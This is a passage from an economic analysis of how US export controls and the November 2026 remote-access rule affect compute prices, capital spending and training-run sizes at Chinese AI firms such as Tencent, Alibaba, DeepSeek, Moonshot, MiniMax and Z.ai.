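Prices for older and weaker hardware rose even faster. Servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, went from roughly 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. This is consistent with buyers switching to weaker chips because they could no longer afford the best ones, though A100 traders also had little new stock.

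The grey-market price is a poor guide to what Chinese developers in general pay. When few servers are for sale, the price rises until enough buyers give up, so 7 million yuan is roughly what the least eager remaining buyer was willing to pay. According to Pan and colleagues, some companies could not afford that price and looked into renting. Because demand helped to set the premium, treating it as a cost imposed from outside will lead to a wrong estimate of the elasticity of demand.

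### Why renting was so much cheaper

Pan and colleagues put the rent of a B300 server in China at up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. That is about $38 an hour, 8% less than the American median that IFP reported in December 2025. Rents for long contracts are usually lower than on-demand rates, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show little difference. A Financial Times survey cited by Tom's Hardware found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones by June. Before that, they had been lower because smuggled chips were plentiful.

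A server bought for 7 million yuan and rented out at 190,000 yuan a month takes 37 months to earn back its price, before electricity and other running costs. In the United States, a B300 server takes about 18 months at the median rent. A Chinese owner who paid the old price of 4 million yuan needs 21 months, so rents in April probably still reflected servers bought before the increase. If grey-market prices stay at 7 million yuan, Chinese rents would have to double to about 380,000 yuan a month for a server to earn back its price as quickly as in the United States.

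Part of the increase in rents during 2026 was unrelated to the controls. OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy chips freely, also raised prices and limited use as demand surged, and Fortune reported that Chinese developers did the same. Those are prices for using models, so they are only indirect evidence of what compute costs. If rents rise by the same percentage in both countries, the percentage premium doesn't change, but Chinese labs still have to pay more for compute.

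Renting abroad was probably the cheapest way to get large numbers of the best chips. Data centres outside China could buy Blackwell chips at normal prices, so their costs were close to those of an American cloud provider, though they may have charged extra for legal risk. Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that Chinese labs still relied largely on such offshore partners to train frontier models. The premium on their largest runs may therefore have been close to zero, even while a server in China cost twice the American price. Growth in those runs before November 2026 is weak evidence of how the labs would respond to a 50% premium, because many labs weren't paying one.

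### What the remote-access rule does to the price

The rule of 19 November 2026 closes this route to any lab that can't get a licence. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*), and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access (AIAIAI.FYI 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

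A lab that gets a licence will pay little more than before. Other labs will have to turn to the next-cheapest source, renting inside China. SemiAnalysis expects that labs may move their training there and keep serving users from abroad. Chinese rents were close to American ones in the spring, but they will probably rise once the displaced labs bid for the same servers. The next options are grey-market servers, at a premium of 60% to 80% or more for a cluster, and Huawei chips, which cost several times as much for training.

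A lab's average cost of compute will rise by less than its cost of adding more. Suppose a lab rents half of its compute abroad and half in China, all at American prices, and has to replace the foreign half with grey-market servers at a premium of 80%. Its average premium is then 40%, but each additional FLOP costs 80% more, and the size of its next training run depends on the 80% premium.

The 90-day deadline also gives labs a reason to train earlier than planned, while they still have access. Chinese use of compute abroad could therefore rise over the winter, just before the price goes up.

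## Does rising spending show that the extra cost is being absorbed?

Chinese firms' spending on AI infrastructure will roughly double in 2026, a year in which the grey-market price of a top Nvidia server in China also doubled. This does not by itself show that the firms are absorbing the extra cost, because spending could also double if demand were quite sensitive to price but AI had become much more valuable.

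### What the firms have spent

The broadest series comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026. It surveys 13 firms: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the three state telecom companies, Huawei, two AI labs and four data-centre operators. Their capital expenditure (capex) on AI infrastructure grew by 33% in 2025. Company plans imply growth of 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and 39% in 2027. These growth rates imply totals of about 460 billion yuan in 2025 and 345 billion in 2024. Rhodium puts American data-centre investment in 2026 at around $800 billion.

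ByteDance is not among the 13, yet Rhodium names its plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026, so the total apparently includes it. This makes the total less certain, because ByteDance is private and its plans reach the press through unnamed sources. In early May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company had raised its planned AI capex from 160 billion to more than 200 billion yuan. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) gave a much higher figure for capital spending of all kinds, more than double the 2025 level. The full $70 billion would equal half of Rhodium's total if ByteDance spent it.

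| Firm | Up to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | under $35 billion in 2025 | over 200 billion yuan planned for AI, or up to $70 billion in all |
| Alibaba | 86 billion yuan in the year to March 2025; 123 billion in calendar 2025 | 118 billion yuan in April–September |
| Tencent | under 5% of revenue in 2023; 77 billion yuan in 2024; 79 billion in 2025 | 166 billion yuan in January–September |
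| Baidu | about 4 billion yuan in April–June 2025 | 11 billion yuan in April–June |

*Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) gives the calendar 2025 figures for Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba has since spent nearly as much in six months as it did in all of 2025. *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), from the financial portal 东方财富网, gives Tencent's nine-month total, which exceeds its spending in 2024 and 2025 combined.

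Estimates usually combine telecom companies with internet firms. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News) reports that researchers at Renmin University expected the two groups to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, about 180 billion more than in 2024. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) cites a UBS estimate of about 400 billion yuan for the leading internet companies' capex alone that year. *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (The Daily Star) gives Bank of America's estimate of up to 700 billion yuan for AI capex in the whole country. The highest estimate is 75% above the lowest, a bigger gap than full absorption of a 50% premium would create. Testing for absorption therefore requires following one series over time instead of comparing a total from one source with a later total from another.

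Even a consistent capex series is a poor measure of compute. Tencent's capex includes offices, land and intellectual property, according to its *Announcement of the Results* (2026). Capex also leaves out rented compute. A lab that rents servers in Malaysia records the rent as an operating cost, while the owner of the data centre records the capex. If the remote-access rule of November 2026 pushes that lab to buy servers in China instead, Chinese capex will rise even if the lab ends up with less compute.

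### Why a doubling fits almost any elasticity

Suppose the price of compute rises by a factor P. Let D be the factor by which purchases would have grown at the old price, because AI had become more valuable. Spending then grows by:

D × P^(1 + elasticity)

For a doubling of spending and a 50% price rise, this gives:

| Elasticity | Growth in demand at the old price | Actual growth in compute | Compute lost to the price rise |
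|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +33% | +33% | none |
| -0.5 | +63% | +33% | 18% |
| -1 | +100% | +33% | 33% |
| -1.5 | +145% | +33% | 46% |

Prices, spending and compute are the same in every row, so we could not tell which row is right even with perfect data on all three. The rows differ only in how much the firms would have bought if the price hadn't risen, which nobody observes. The 50% price rise is close to the 46% rise in average chip import prices implied by BOFIT's figures. Even if prices rose by only 10%, the same range of elasticities would correspond to demand growth of 82% to 110% at unchanged prices, and no estimate of demand is precise enough to narrow that range.

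Alibaba's revenue doesn't measure D properly, because it rises when Alibaba charges more and is held down when Alibaba has no more servers to rent out. The implied elasticity also depends on which revenue figure is used. Revenue from outside cloud customers rose by 64% in the year to the September quarter, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, an article on Tencent's news site. If demand grew by that much, the elasticity would be about -0.5. But revenue from AI products at least doubled over the same year, as it had in each of the previous 12 quarters, which would put the elasticity at -1 or beyond.

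Alibaba's capex in the September quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier, which the company attributed to faster expansion of computing capacity, more expensive chip components, more processors for AI agents and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Alibaba did not say how much each contributed. More expensive components raise spending on the same number of servers, whereas demand for AI agents would have raised spending even if prices had not changed.

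The effect of export controls also has to be measured against what firms would have spent without them, rather than against last year's spending. Suppose a firm spent 100 million yuan on compute in 2025 and 200 million in 2026, but would have spent 300 million in 2026 without the controls. Its spending doubled, but it absorbed none of the extra cost, because the controls reduced both its spending and the compute it bought.

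### How Tencent's spending fell and recovered

If supply changes for reasons unrelated to a firm's plans, the firm's purchases show how the shortage affected it. Tencent comes close to such a natural experiment because its spending fell during 2025, amid a worldwide AI boom, and then rose more than sixfold within a year.

| Quarter | Tencent's capex (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 27.5 |
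| April–June 2025 | 19.1 |
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 |
| October–December 2025 | about 19 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 |
| April–June 2026 | 52.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 |

Tencent told investors to expect 2025 capex in the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, which analysts took to mean about 90 billion yuan, according to KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*. Tencent spent 79 billion, slightly more than in 2024. It attributed the shortfall to the availability of AI chips and said its strategy had not changed, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Rhodium gives the same explanation and contrasts Tencent with Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has better access to overseas data centres. In the same quarter, Alibaba spent 31.5 billion yuan and Tencent spent 13 billion.

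Tencent spent the least in autumn 2025, when the grey-market premium on a B300 server was 17%, and the most a year later, after the premium had passed 100%. Its purchases evidently followed supply rather than price.

Some of the fall may still have been voluntary. By November 2025 Tencent was telling investors that it had enough chips for its own needs, and the research firm Morningstar noted that renting chips to others was not a priority for it. So the shortage mainly affected cloud customers. But executives have a reason to reassure shareholders, and on the same earnings call Tencent (2025) mentioned "supply chain constraints on sourcing GPUs" as a drag on the business that includes its cloud. Traders were selling smuggled servers at a modest markup at the time. As a large listed company, Tencent may have found the legal risk too high, or the extra servers may not have been worth even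 17% more to it. The spending figures are consistent with both explanations.

Supply improved in 2026, but not mainly because of Nvidia. Rhodium reports that the manufacturer SMIC delivered more domestic chips. Nvidia's H200s came late and in small numbers. On 14 July the official in charge of US export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s over the following weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that their American licences covered up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

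If H200 and B300 servers differ in price as much as they do in rent, servers containing 10,000 H200s cost about 2.5 billion yuan before tariffs. That is 3% of what Tencent spent in the September quarter. Even 100,000 H200s would cost less than a third of that quarter's spending. Domestic chips, other equipment and higher prices must account for most of the rise.

Part of the rise also reflects timing, because a prepayment secures a place in the queue for servers that may arrive much later. Rhodium found about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in Tencent's operating cash flow for the June quarter, nearly as much as its reported capex. Tencent's management called its mid-2026 cash payments abnormally high and expected prepayments to fall now that it had signed long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.

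### Where the extra money goes when chips are scarce

When chips are rationed, the effect of a larger budget depends on who sets the price. Nvidia sets the price of licensed chips, so a firm that has bought its full allotment leaves the rest of its budget unspent, and its capex falls short of plan. This seems to be what happened to Tencent in 2025. In the grey market, buyers bid against each other for a limited stock. If traders have 1,000 servers to sell and the buyers' combined budget grows by 50%, the price rises by 50% and the buyers still get 1,000 servers.

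Domestic chips fall between these cases because suppliers can expand, but only slowly. Suppose a 1% higher price increases the supply of compute by only 0.2%, and demand has an elasticity of -0.5, in the middle of the plausible range. If AI becomes more valuable and buyers want 50% more compute at the old price, the price has to rise by about 79% for supply to match demand again. Compute then grows by 12% and spending doubles, but nearly all the extra money goes to suppliers and traders through higher prices.

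Long-term contracts and prepayments give a chipmaker the confidence, and some of the cash, to build new production lines. High spending in 2026 could therefore lower the price of compute in 2028, even if it mostly raises prices now.

### Would they pay more, wait or cut back?

Company plans can be more informative than spending totals, because executives sometimes explain why they changed their plans. One of Feng's sources said that ByteDance raised its budget because of its growing commitment to AI as well as rising memory costs. Raising the budget to cover memory costs is absorption, but the source did not say how much of the increase each reason explained. A 25% larger budget would buy 14% more equipment than ByteDance had planned if equipment prices rose 10%, but 11% less if they rose 40%.

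Memory prices rose worldwide, so American firms had to pay more too. ByteDance may be more willing to cover a cost that its rivals share than one that only Chinese firms face.

Ordinary companies seem to have gone over budget as well. Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese executives in which 80% said they were spending more on infrastructure than planned, mostly because of the high cost of AI projects. They also expected to raise the domestic share of their chip budgets from 30% to 46% within a year. These executives work in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, where AI is a smaller part of total costs than for a lab. If their projects did not also grow, their answers suggest an elasticity between 0 and -1 over a few months.

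Tencent's plans are a better test. Its president, Martin Lau, said in November that equipment prices would stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. Tencent still plans to keep its spending near its peak through 2027, whereas a very price-sensitive buyer would wait. Suppose a server costs 1 million yuan now and will cost 700,000 in 2028. Waiting would save 300,000 yuan, so buying now makes sense if the server brings in at least that much in the meantime, after running costs. Tencent evidently thinks that it will, or that falling behind would cost more than waiting would save. This is fairly good evidence that its demand is inelastic in the short run, although some of the spending may already be fixed by contract.

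Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that AI servers should earn back their cost within three years. If a server stays useful for five years and its yearly income holds up, its price could rise by two-thirds before Alibaba lost money on it, ignoring interest, so a 50% rise would not stop the purchase. But Wu was describing AI investment in general. A price rise would first affect the last servers Alibaba decides to buy, which probably earn less than the typical one.

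Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Wu said Alibaba was likely to spend "far, far" more than the 380 billion yuan over three years it had promised in February 2025. The American rules then changed, and by 19 November he was warning that changes in computing policy around the world might lead Alibaba to lower both its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan, as 饶 reports. He still expected spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

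If Alibaba buys less compute and also spends less, either its price elasticity of demand is beyond -1 or it can't get the chips at all. The second explanation is more likely, because Wu also spoke of uncertain supply and the new American rule requires licences rather than setting a price. Either way, this is the clearest sign so far that a large Chinese buyer may not respond to tighter controls by spending more.

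### Comparison with American firms

American technology companies went through the same AI boom and the same memory shortage without paying a premium for Nvidia chips. If Chinese demand would have grown as fast as American demand at American prices, comparing the two countries gives an estimate of the elasticity. Chinese spending growth divided by American spending growth then equals the rise in China's relative price, raised to the power of 1 plus the elasticity.

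The rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. That is growth of 115%. Moody's expects six American companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026. Their 2025 total is less clear. Forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft cited by The Daily Star, together with Gordon's figure for Meta, add up to about $357 billion. American growth would be 120% if the other two companies spent nothing in 2025, and about 75% if they spent $90 billion.

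The grey-market cost of a B300 cluster is one possible measure of the relative price. It rose by about 44% relative to the American cost between late 2025 and April 2026. Many firms rented abroad and never paid that price, so the table also includes a 10% rise.

| American spending growth | Elasticity if China's relative price rose 44% | Elasticity if it rose 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | -0.4 | above zero |
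| 100% | -0.8 | -0.2 |
| 120% | -1.1 | -1.2 |

The elasticities range from below -1 to positive, which is the wrong sign, and other sources widen the range. BOFIT cites a Rhodium estimate that American data-centre investment in 2025 was about ten times China's. Applying that ratio to the Moody's figures would put growth in American investment in 2026 at only about 20% and make the elasticity positive in both columns.

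The comparison largely removes the effects of the worldwide rise in memory prices, better models and the popularity of AI agents, which should affect both countries, but it still reflects changes that happened only in China. SMIC's larger output let Chinese firms catch up on purchases they couldn't make in 2025, which makes their demand look less price-sensitive than it is. Weak household spending limits the profits that Chinese platforms can put into AI, which makes demand look more price-sensitive than it is.

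China also started from a much lower base. Four American giants spent 5.36 trillion yuan on capex over five years, compared with 630 billion for seven Chinese internet companies other than ByteDance, according to a Chinese blogger translated in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*. Fast growth from that base may reflect a late start, and the gap in spending is too large for the premium alone to explain. The gap in spending also differs from the gap in capacity. Moody's notes that land, labour and construction cost less in China, and it cites International Energy Agency figures of 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025. Those figures include data centres that do no AI work.

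### Training or serving users?

None of these capex figures separates training from serving users, and the same servers can often do both. The companies' other disclosures suggest that much of the growth is for serving. Alibaba is buying more ordinary processors because AI agents need them. Lau described Tencent's new infrastructure as mainly for launching AI businesses, though Tencent can later use it to train new models.

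Higher spending on serving can hide a fall in the compute a firm buys for training. For example, a firm might raise its capex from 100 billion to 200 billion yuan while the share for training drops from 40% to 20%, so it spends 40 billion on training in both years. If the price of compute rises 50% between those years, the firm buys a third more compute in total but a third less for training.

Tencent's outlook resembles this case. On the day the company reported record capex of 81.4 billion yuan, or 39% of its revenue, Lau said that restrictions on advanced chips would affect training and that its next-generation model might take longer to release, though he considered domestic chips fully adequate for serving users. Tencent's compute budget had grown sixfold in a year, but the extra spending had not removed the risk of a delay to its next model.

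Domestic chips can still help training indirectly. Suppose a firm owns 100,000 Nvidia chips and uses half for training and half to serve users. If it moves 30,000 chips' worth of the serving work to Huawei servers, it has 60% more Nvidia compute for training without buying any more Nvidia chips. Spending on chips that are poorly suited to training could therefore protect the largest training runs, provided the firm's Nvidia chips sit in clusters large enough to train on.

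## What have China's frontier labs done with their training runs?

Capex totals cover both training and serving users, but several Chinese labs publish enough about their models for outsiders to calculate the training compute alone. In 2026, the largest Chinese runs with such details used about 10^25 FLOP, or perhaps twice that. An American lab had already used 5 × 10^26 FLOP on one model in 2025. A cost premium of 50% or 100% explains only a small part of that gap.

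### How large are the runs?

The usual estimate of training compute is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Most large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, follows the same convention.

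*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which the same formula puts at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its July 2026 model, lists 104 billion active parameters. The training run took about 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, or about 2 × 10^25 if it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4. Ryan Cunningham estimates that such a model would need five days on 50,000 GB300s, which implies a similar total of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips run in FP8 at 30% utilisation.

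The last column of the table shows what each run would cost to rent on H800s at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | $9 million |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | $7 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | First half of 2026 | 9 × 10^24 | $21 million |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | $22–45 million |
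| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | $900 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $1.1 billion |

The estimate for R1 comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP, and its research summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The evidence for the size of American runs in 2026 is much weaker. The newsletter TheWhiteBox puts Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos above 10^27 FLOP but doesn't show a calculation. That is plausible, since training compute growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

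The Chinese figures are probably a little low, because 6ND applied to pretraining tokens leaves out reinforcement learning. The table may also be missing the largest Chinese run, which could be ByteDance's Doubao Pro. Epoch AI guesses that this model, like Grok, performs poorly for the compute used to train it.

xAI is an extreme comparison too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Other American labs were putting much of their compute into experiments before committing to a very large run. They could buy chips freely and still held back, so a modest run is not by itself a sign of export controls. Epoch AI's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 set out to match, is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times R1's compute rather than a hundred times.

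### How fast are they growing?

Epoch AI compared China with the rest of the world by following the ten most compute-intensive models to date in each group, keeping only those that handle language. From late 2021 to January 2025, training compute grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. Using only the largest model in each group gives rates of 3.1 and 4.2, and fitting the Chinese trend differently gives 3.5 instead of 2.9.

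Chinese training runs grew 2.9x a year while foreign ones grew 4.8x, so Chinese runs shrank by a factor of about five relative to foreign ones over the whole period. If a 50% cost premium were the only cause, the elasticity would have to be about -4, far beyond any estimate for similar demand. A constant premium also wouldn't explain the slower growth, because it would make runs smaller once, after which they should grow as fast as before. The slower Chinese trend started in October 2021, a year before the first export controls.

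DeepSeek's training compute slightly more than doubled between R1 and V4, or grew about twofold a year. Moonshot's grew between 3.3-fold and 6.7-fold in the year from K2 to K3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth at the world frontier at fivefold a year since 2020, so Moonshot may have kept pace while DeepSeek fell behind. Both labs face the same controls, so the difference has to come from their money, their access to rented chips or their plans. However, two models from each lab are weak evidence for a growth rate.

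The gap between the United States and China is smaller in total compute than in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The ratio is about seven to one, whereas Grok 4 used 25 to 50 times as much compute as K3.

China could therefore train a larger model than it has so far if someone devoted more of the existing chips to it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. That would make Horinger equivalent to about 105,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in three months at 25% utilisation. Even if Huawei's chips made progress only 40% of the time, the run would be four times the higher estimate for K3. But a data centre that serves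 many customers can't easily stop serving them for three months, and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has reportedly complained that China spreads its resources over far too many companies building the same kind of model.

### What DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 and 2026

In a 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. He was describing rationing, where supply rather than price limits how much a buyer can get. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, but Liang also ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer Quant. Renting the compute for a run like R1's would have cost only about $9 million. A 50% premium would have added $4.5 million, which a successful hedge fund could pay.

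Two years later, in May 2026, Liang spoke to prospective investors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine (Feng, 2026). Momentum Works (2026) translated parts of an unofficial recording and warns of possible errors. iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) collects 52 remarks whose wording may differ slightly from the original. Liang was also raising money, which gave him a reason to stress what more money could do.

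According to the minutes, DeepSeek buys all the compute it can get at a reasonable price but can't overpay by too much. This means that supply is again limiting its purchases at reasonable prices, but also that it has a reservation price, perhaps as high as the 200% premium in one account of the meeting. An economist who observed DeepSeek's purchases only below that price would measure an elasticity of zero and might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek would pay any price.

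Liang also reportedly said that DeepSeek would be doing very well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in the year, though it had just raised more than 50 billion. If money were the immediate limit, a lab this far behind in compute would presumably spend faster. Zhang reports that, according to the minutes, production capacity was the main constraint on Huawei's new systems. This suggests that DeepSeek expected to have trouble finding enough to buy, although Liang may also have wanted the money to last.

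Suppose DeepSeek does spend 20 billion yuan a year, all of it on compute. The money from the round then lasts 30 months. If prices rise by 50% and DeepSeek buys the same equipment, it spends 30 billion a year and the money lasts 20 months. The higher prices don't affect its training runs in the first year, but DeepSeek eventually has to either buy less or raise money again ten months sooner.

In iFeng's version, Liang said that DeepSeek believes bigger is better and trains models of their current size because its resources are limited, not because that size is enough. This rules out a fixed capability target. He also said that when compute is limited, better efficiency lets a lab train a larger model, whereas big companies can solve the problem by adding resources. A lab with a fixed target would instead use the efficiency gain to buy fewer FLOP. A lab that uses every FLOP it can get and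 uses efficiency gains to increase capability has either a fixed budget, which implies an elasticity of -1, or a fixed supply of compute.

### Could DeepSeek afford a frontier run?

According to the minutes, Liang reportedly said that the largest current models have about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for China's best, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent its whole funding round on computing power. This is the one claim in the minutes that can be checked with arithmetic.

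He put the requirement at about 50,000 GB300s. In three months at 30% utilisation these would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, the size of Grok 4's run, and enough to train 800 billion active parameters on roughly 100 trillion tokens. Buying that much capacity in B300 servers, with networking and energy in IFP's proportions, would produce the following bills:

| Way of getting 50,000 chips | Price used | Cost | Share of the $7.4 billion round |
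|---|---|---|---|
| Buy in the United States | $550,000 per server | $4.8 billion | 65% |
| Buy on the Chinese grey market | 7 million yuan per server | $7.8 billion | 105% |
| Rent in China for three months | 190,000 yuan per server per month | $0.5 billion | 7% |

The premium could determine whether a lab that has to buy its cluster can afford a frontier run. DeepSeek's whole funding round would more than cover the cluster at the American price but fall just short at the Chinese one. This is the clearest case so far in which a higher price alone would stop a Chinese frontier run. Huawei's chips would not help, because it takes eight to ten Ascends to replace each GB300, and the chips alone would cost more than DeepSeek raised.

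At April's rents, though, DeepSeek could have paid for the final run and all the experiments around it, even if the run took only a tenth of research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. Liang's remark makes sense only if nobody would rent DeepSeek 6,250 connected servers at close to that price. Traders in China were selling servers in small lots, and a bid for thousands at once would have pushed rents up sharply. So "cannot afford" here probably means that chips are too scarce for DeepSeek to rent that many at the quoted price.

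DeepSeek's actual fleet was much smaller. Zhang reports that it was equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of it had arrived in the previous two months. If that means H100s, the whole fleet could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, four times the compute used to pretrain V4. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than three years. V4 was probably trained mostly before the new chips arrived, so the next model will be a better test of how much the extra hardware and money help.

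Liang told the investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", although a state-backed AI fund took part in the round. If he meant it, DeepSeek does not expect anyone to cover its losses. The strategic argument for inelastic demand requires a softer budget constraint than that.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai can pay

MiniMax and Z.ai are the only independent Chinese labs whose accounts give a reliable figure for research compute. Both disclosed it when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the prospectuses to separate final training runs from everything else.

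| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| Research compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs, as a share of that | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, in dollars | about $32 million | about $27 million |

The dollar figures in the last row cover every model that each company released over a year. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, they come to between 1.2 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so no single run can have used much more than 10^25 FLOP. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of the company's training compute, so its largest language models used even less.

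Neither company could have trained a model like Grok 4 at any realistic price. If Z.ai had cancelled all its experiments and put the whole $216 million into one run, it would have reached about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. Removing a 50% price premium would have raised that to less than a third. For these two firms, budget size matters far more than the controls' effect on price.

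Compute made up more than half of each company's total costs, and research compute alone cost each of them more than twice its revenue over the period. A 50% price rise, if either firm had absorbed it in full, would therefore have cost it more than its annual revenue. Such firms can absorb a higher price only with investors' money. The figures end in September 2025, before both companies raised money on the stock market and before grey-market prices rose sharply, so they don't show whether investors did cover higher prices.

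American labs spent far more on compute than Chinese labs. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

### Smaller, cheaper or later

A lab that can't get all the compute it wants can adjust in several ways. High prices and scarcity both encourage most of these adjustments. When chips are rationed, each one is worth more to the lab than it costs, so the lab economises as if the price were that higher value, which economists call the shadow price. Some adjustments are better evidence of price sensitivity than others.

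DeepSeek and Moonshot have both trained sparse models, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's K3 uses just under 4% of its 2.8 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek replaced even the ordinary layers at the start of the network with mixtures of experts. A sparse model is cheaper to train and much cheaper to serve, so a lab with plenty of chips would want one too. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts DeepSeek's emphasis on making its model cheap to use with Moonshot's decision to more than triple its active parameters. Moonshot made that choice during the steepest rise in Chinese server prices, which is hard to reconcile with very price-sensitive demand, although it may have secured its compute earlier or abroad.

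Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from each FLOP as K2 did, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). One reason is a change to attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. Standard attention compares every word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In three-quarters of K3's layers, Moonshot replaced it with a method that keeps a fixed-size running summary. Alibaba and Moonshot have also moved to less precise number formats, according to Brookings.

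Executives attribute this work to a shortage of compute more than to its price. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). A commentator cited by The Decoder says Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it did not have enough GPUs. K3's run used at least three times as many FLOP, in addition to the 2.5-fold efficiency gain. If the gain had merely replaced expensive compute, the run would have been smaller.

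Efficiency has not closed the gap, partly because American labs can adopt the same methods. Epoch AI thinks training on the outputs of stronger models helps lagging labs most, perhaps severalfold, but not tenfold. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Such data is a substitute for compute, and the export controls do not affect the data's price. The commentator scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was four to five months behind the best released American models, a much smaller gap than the difference in FLOP suggests, though American labs were holding back stronger models at the time.

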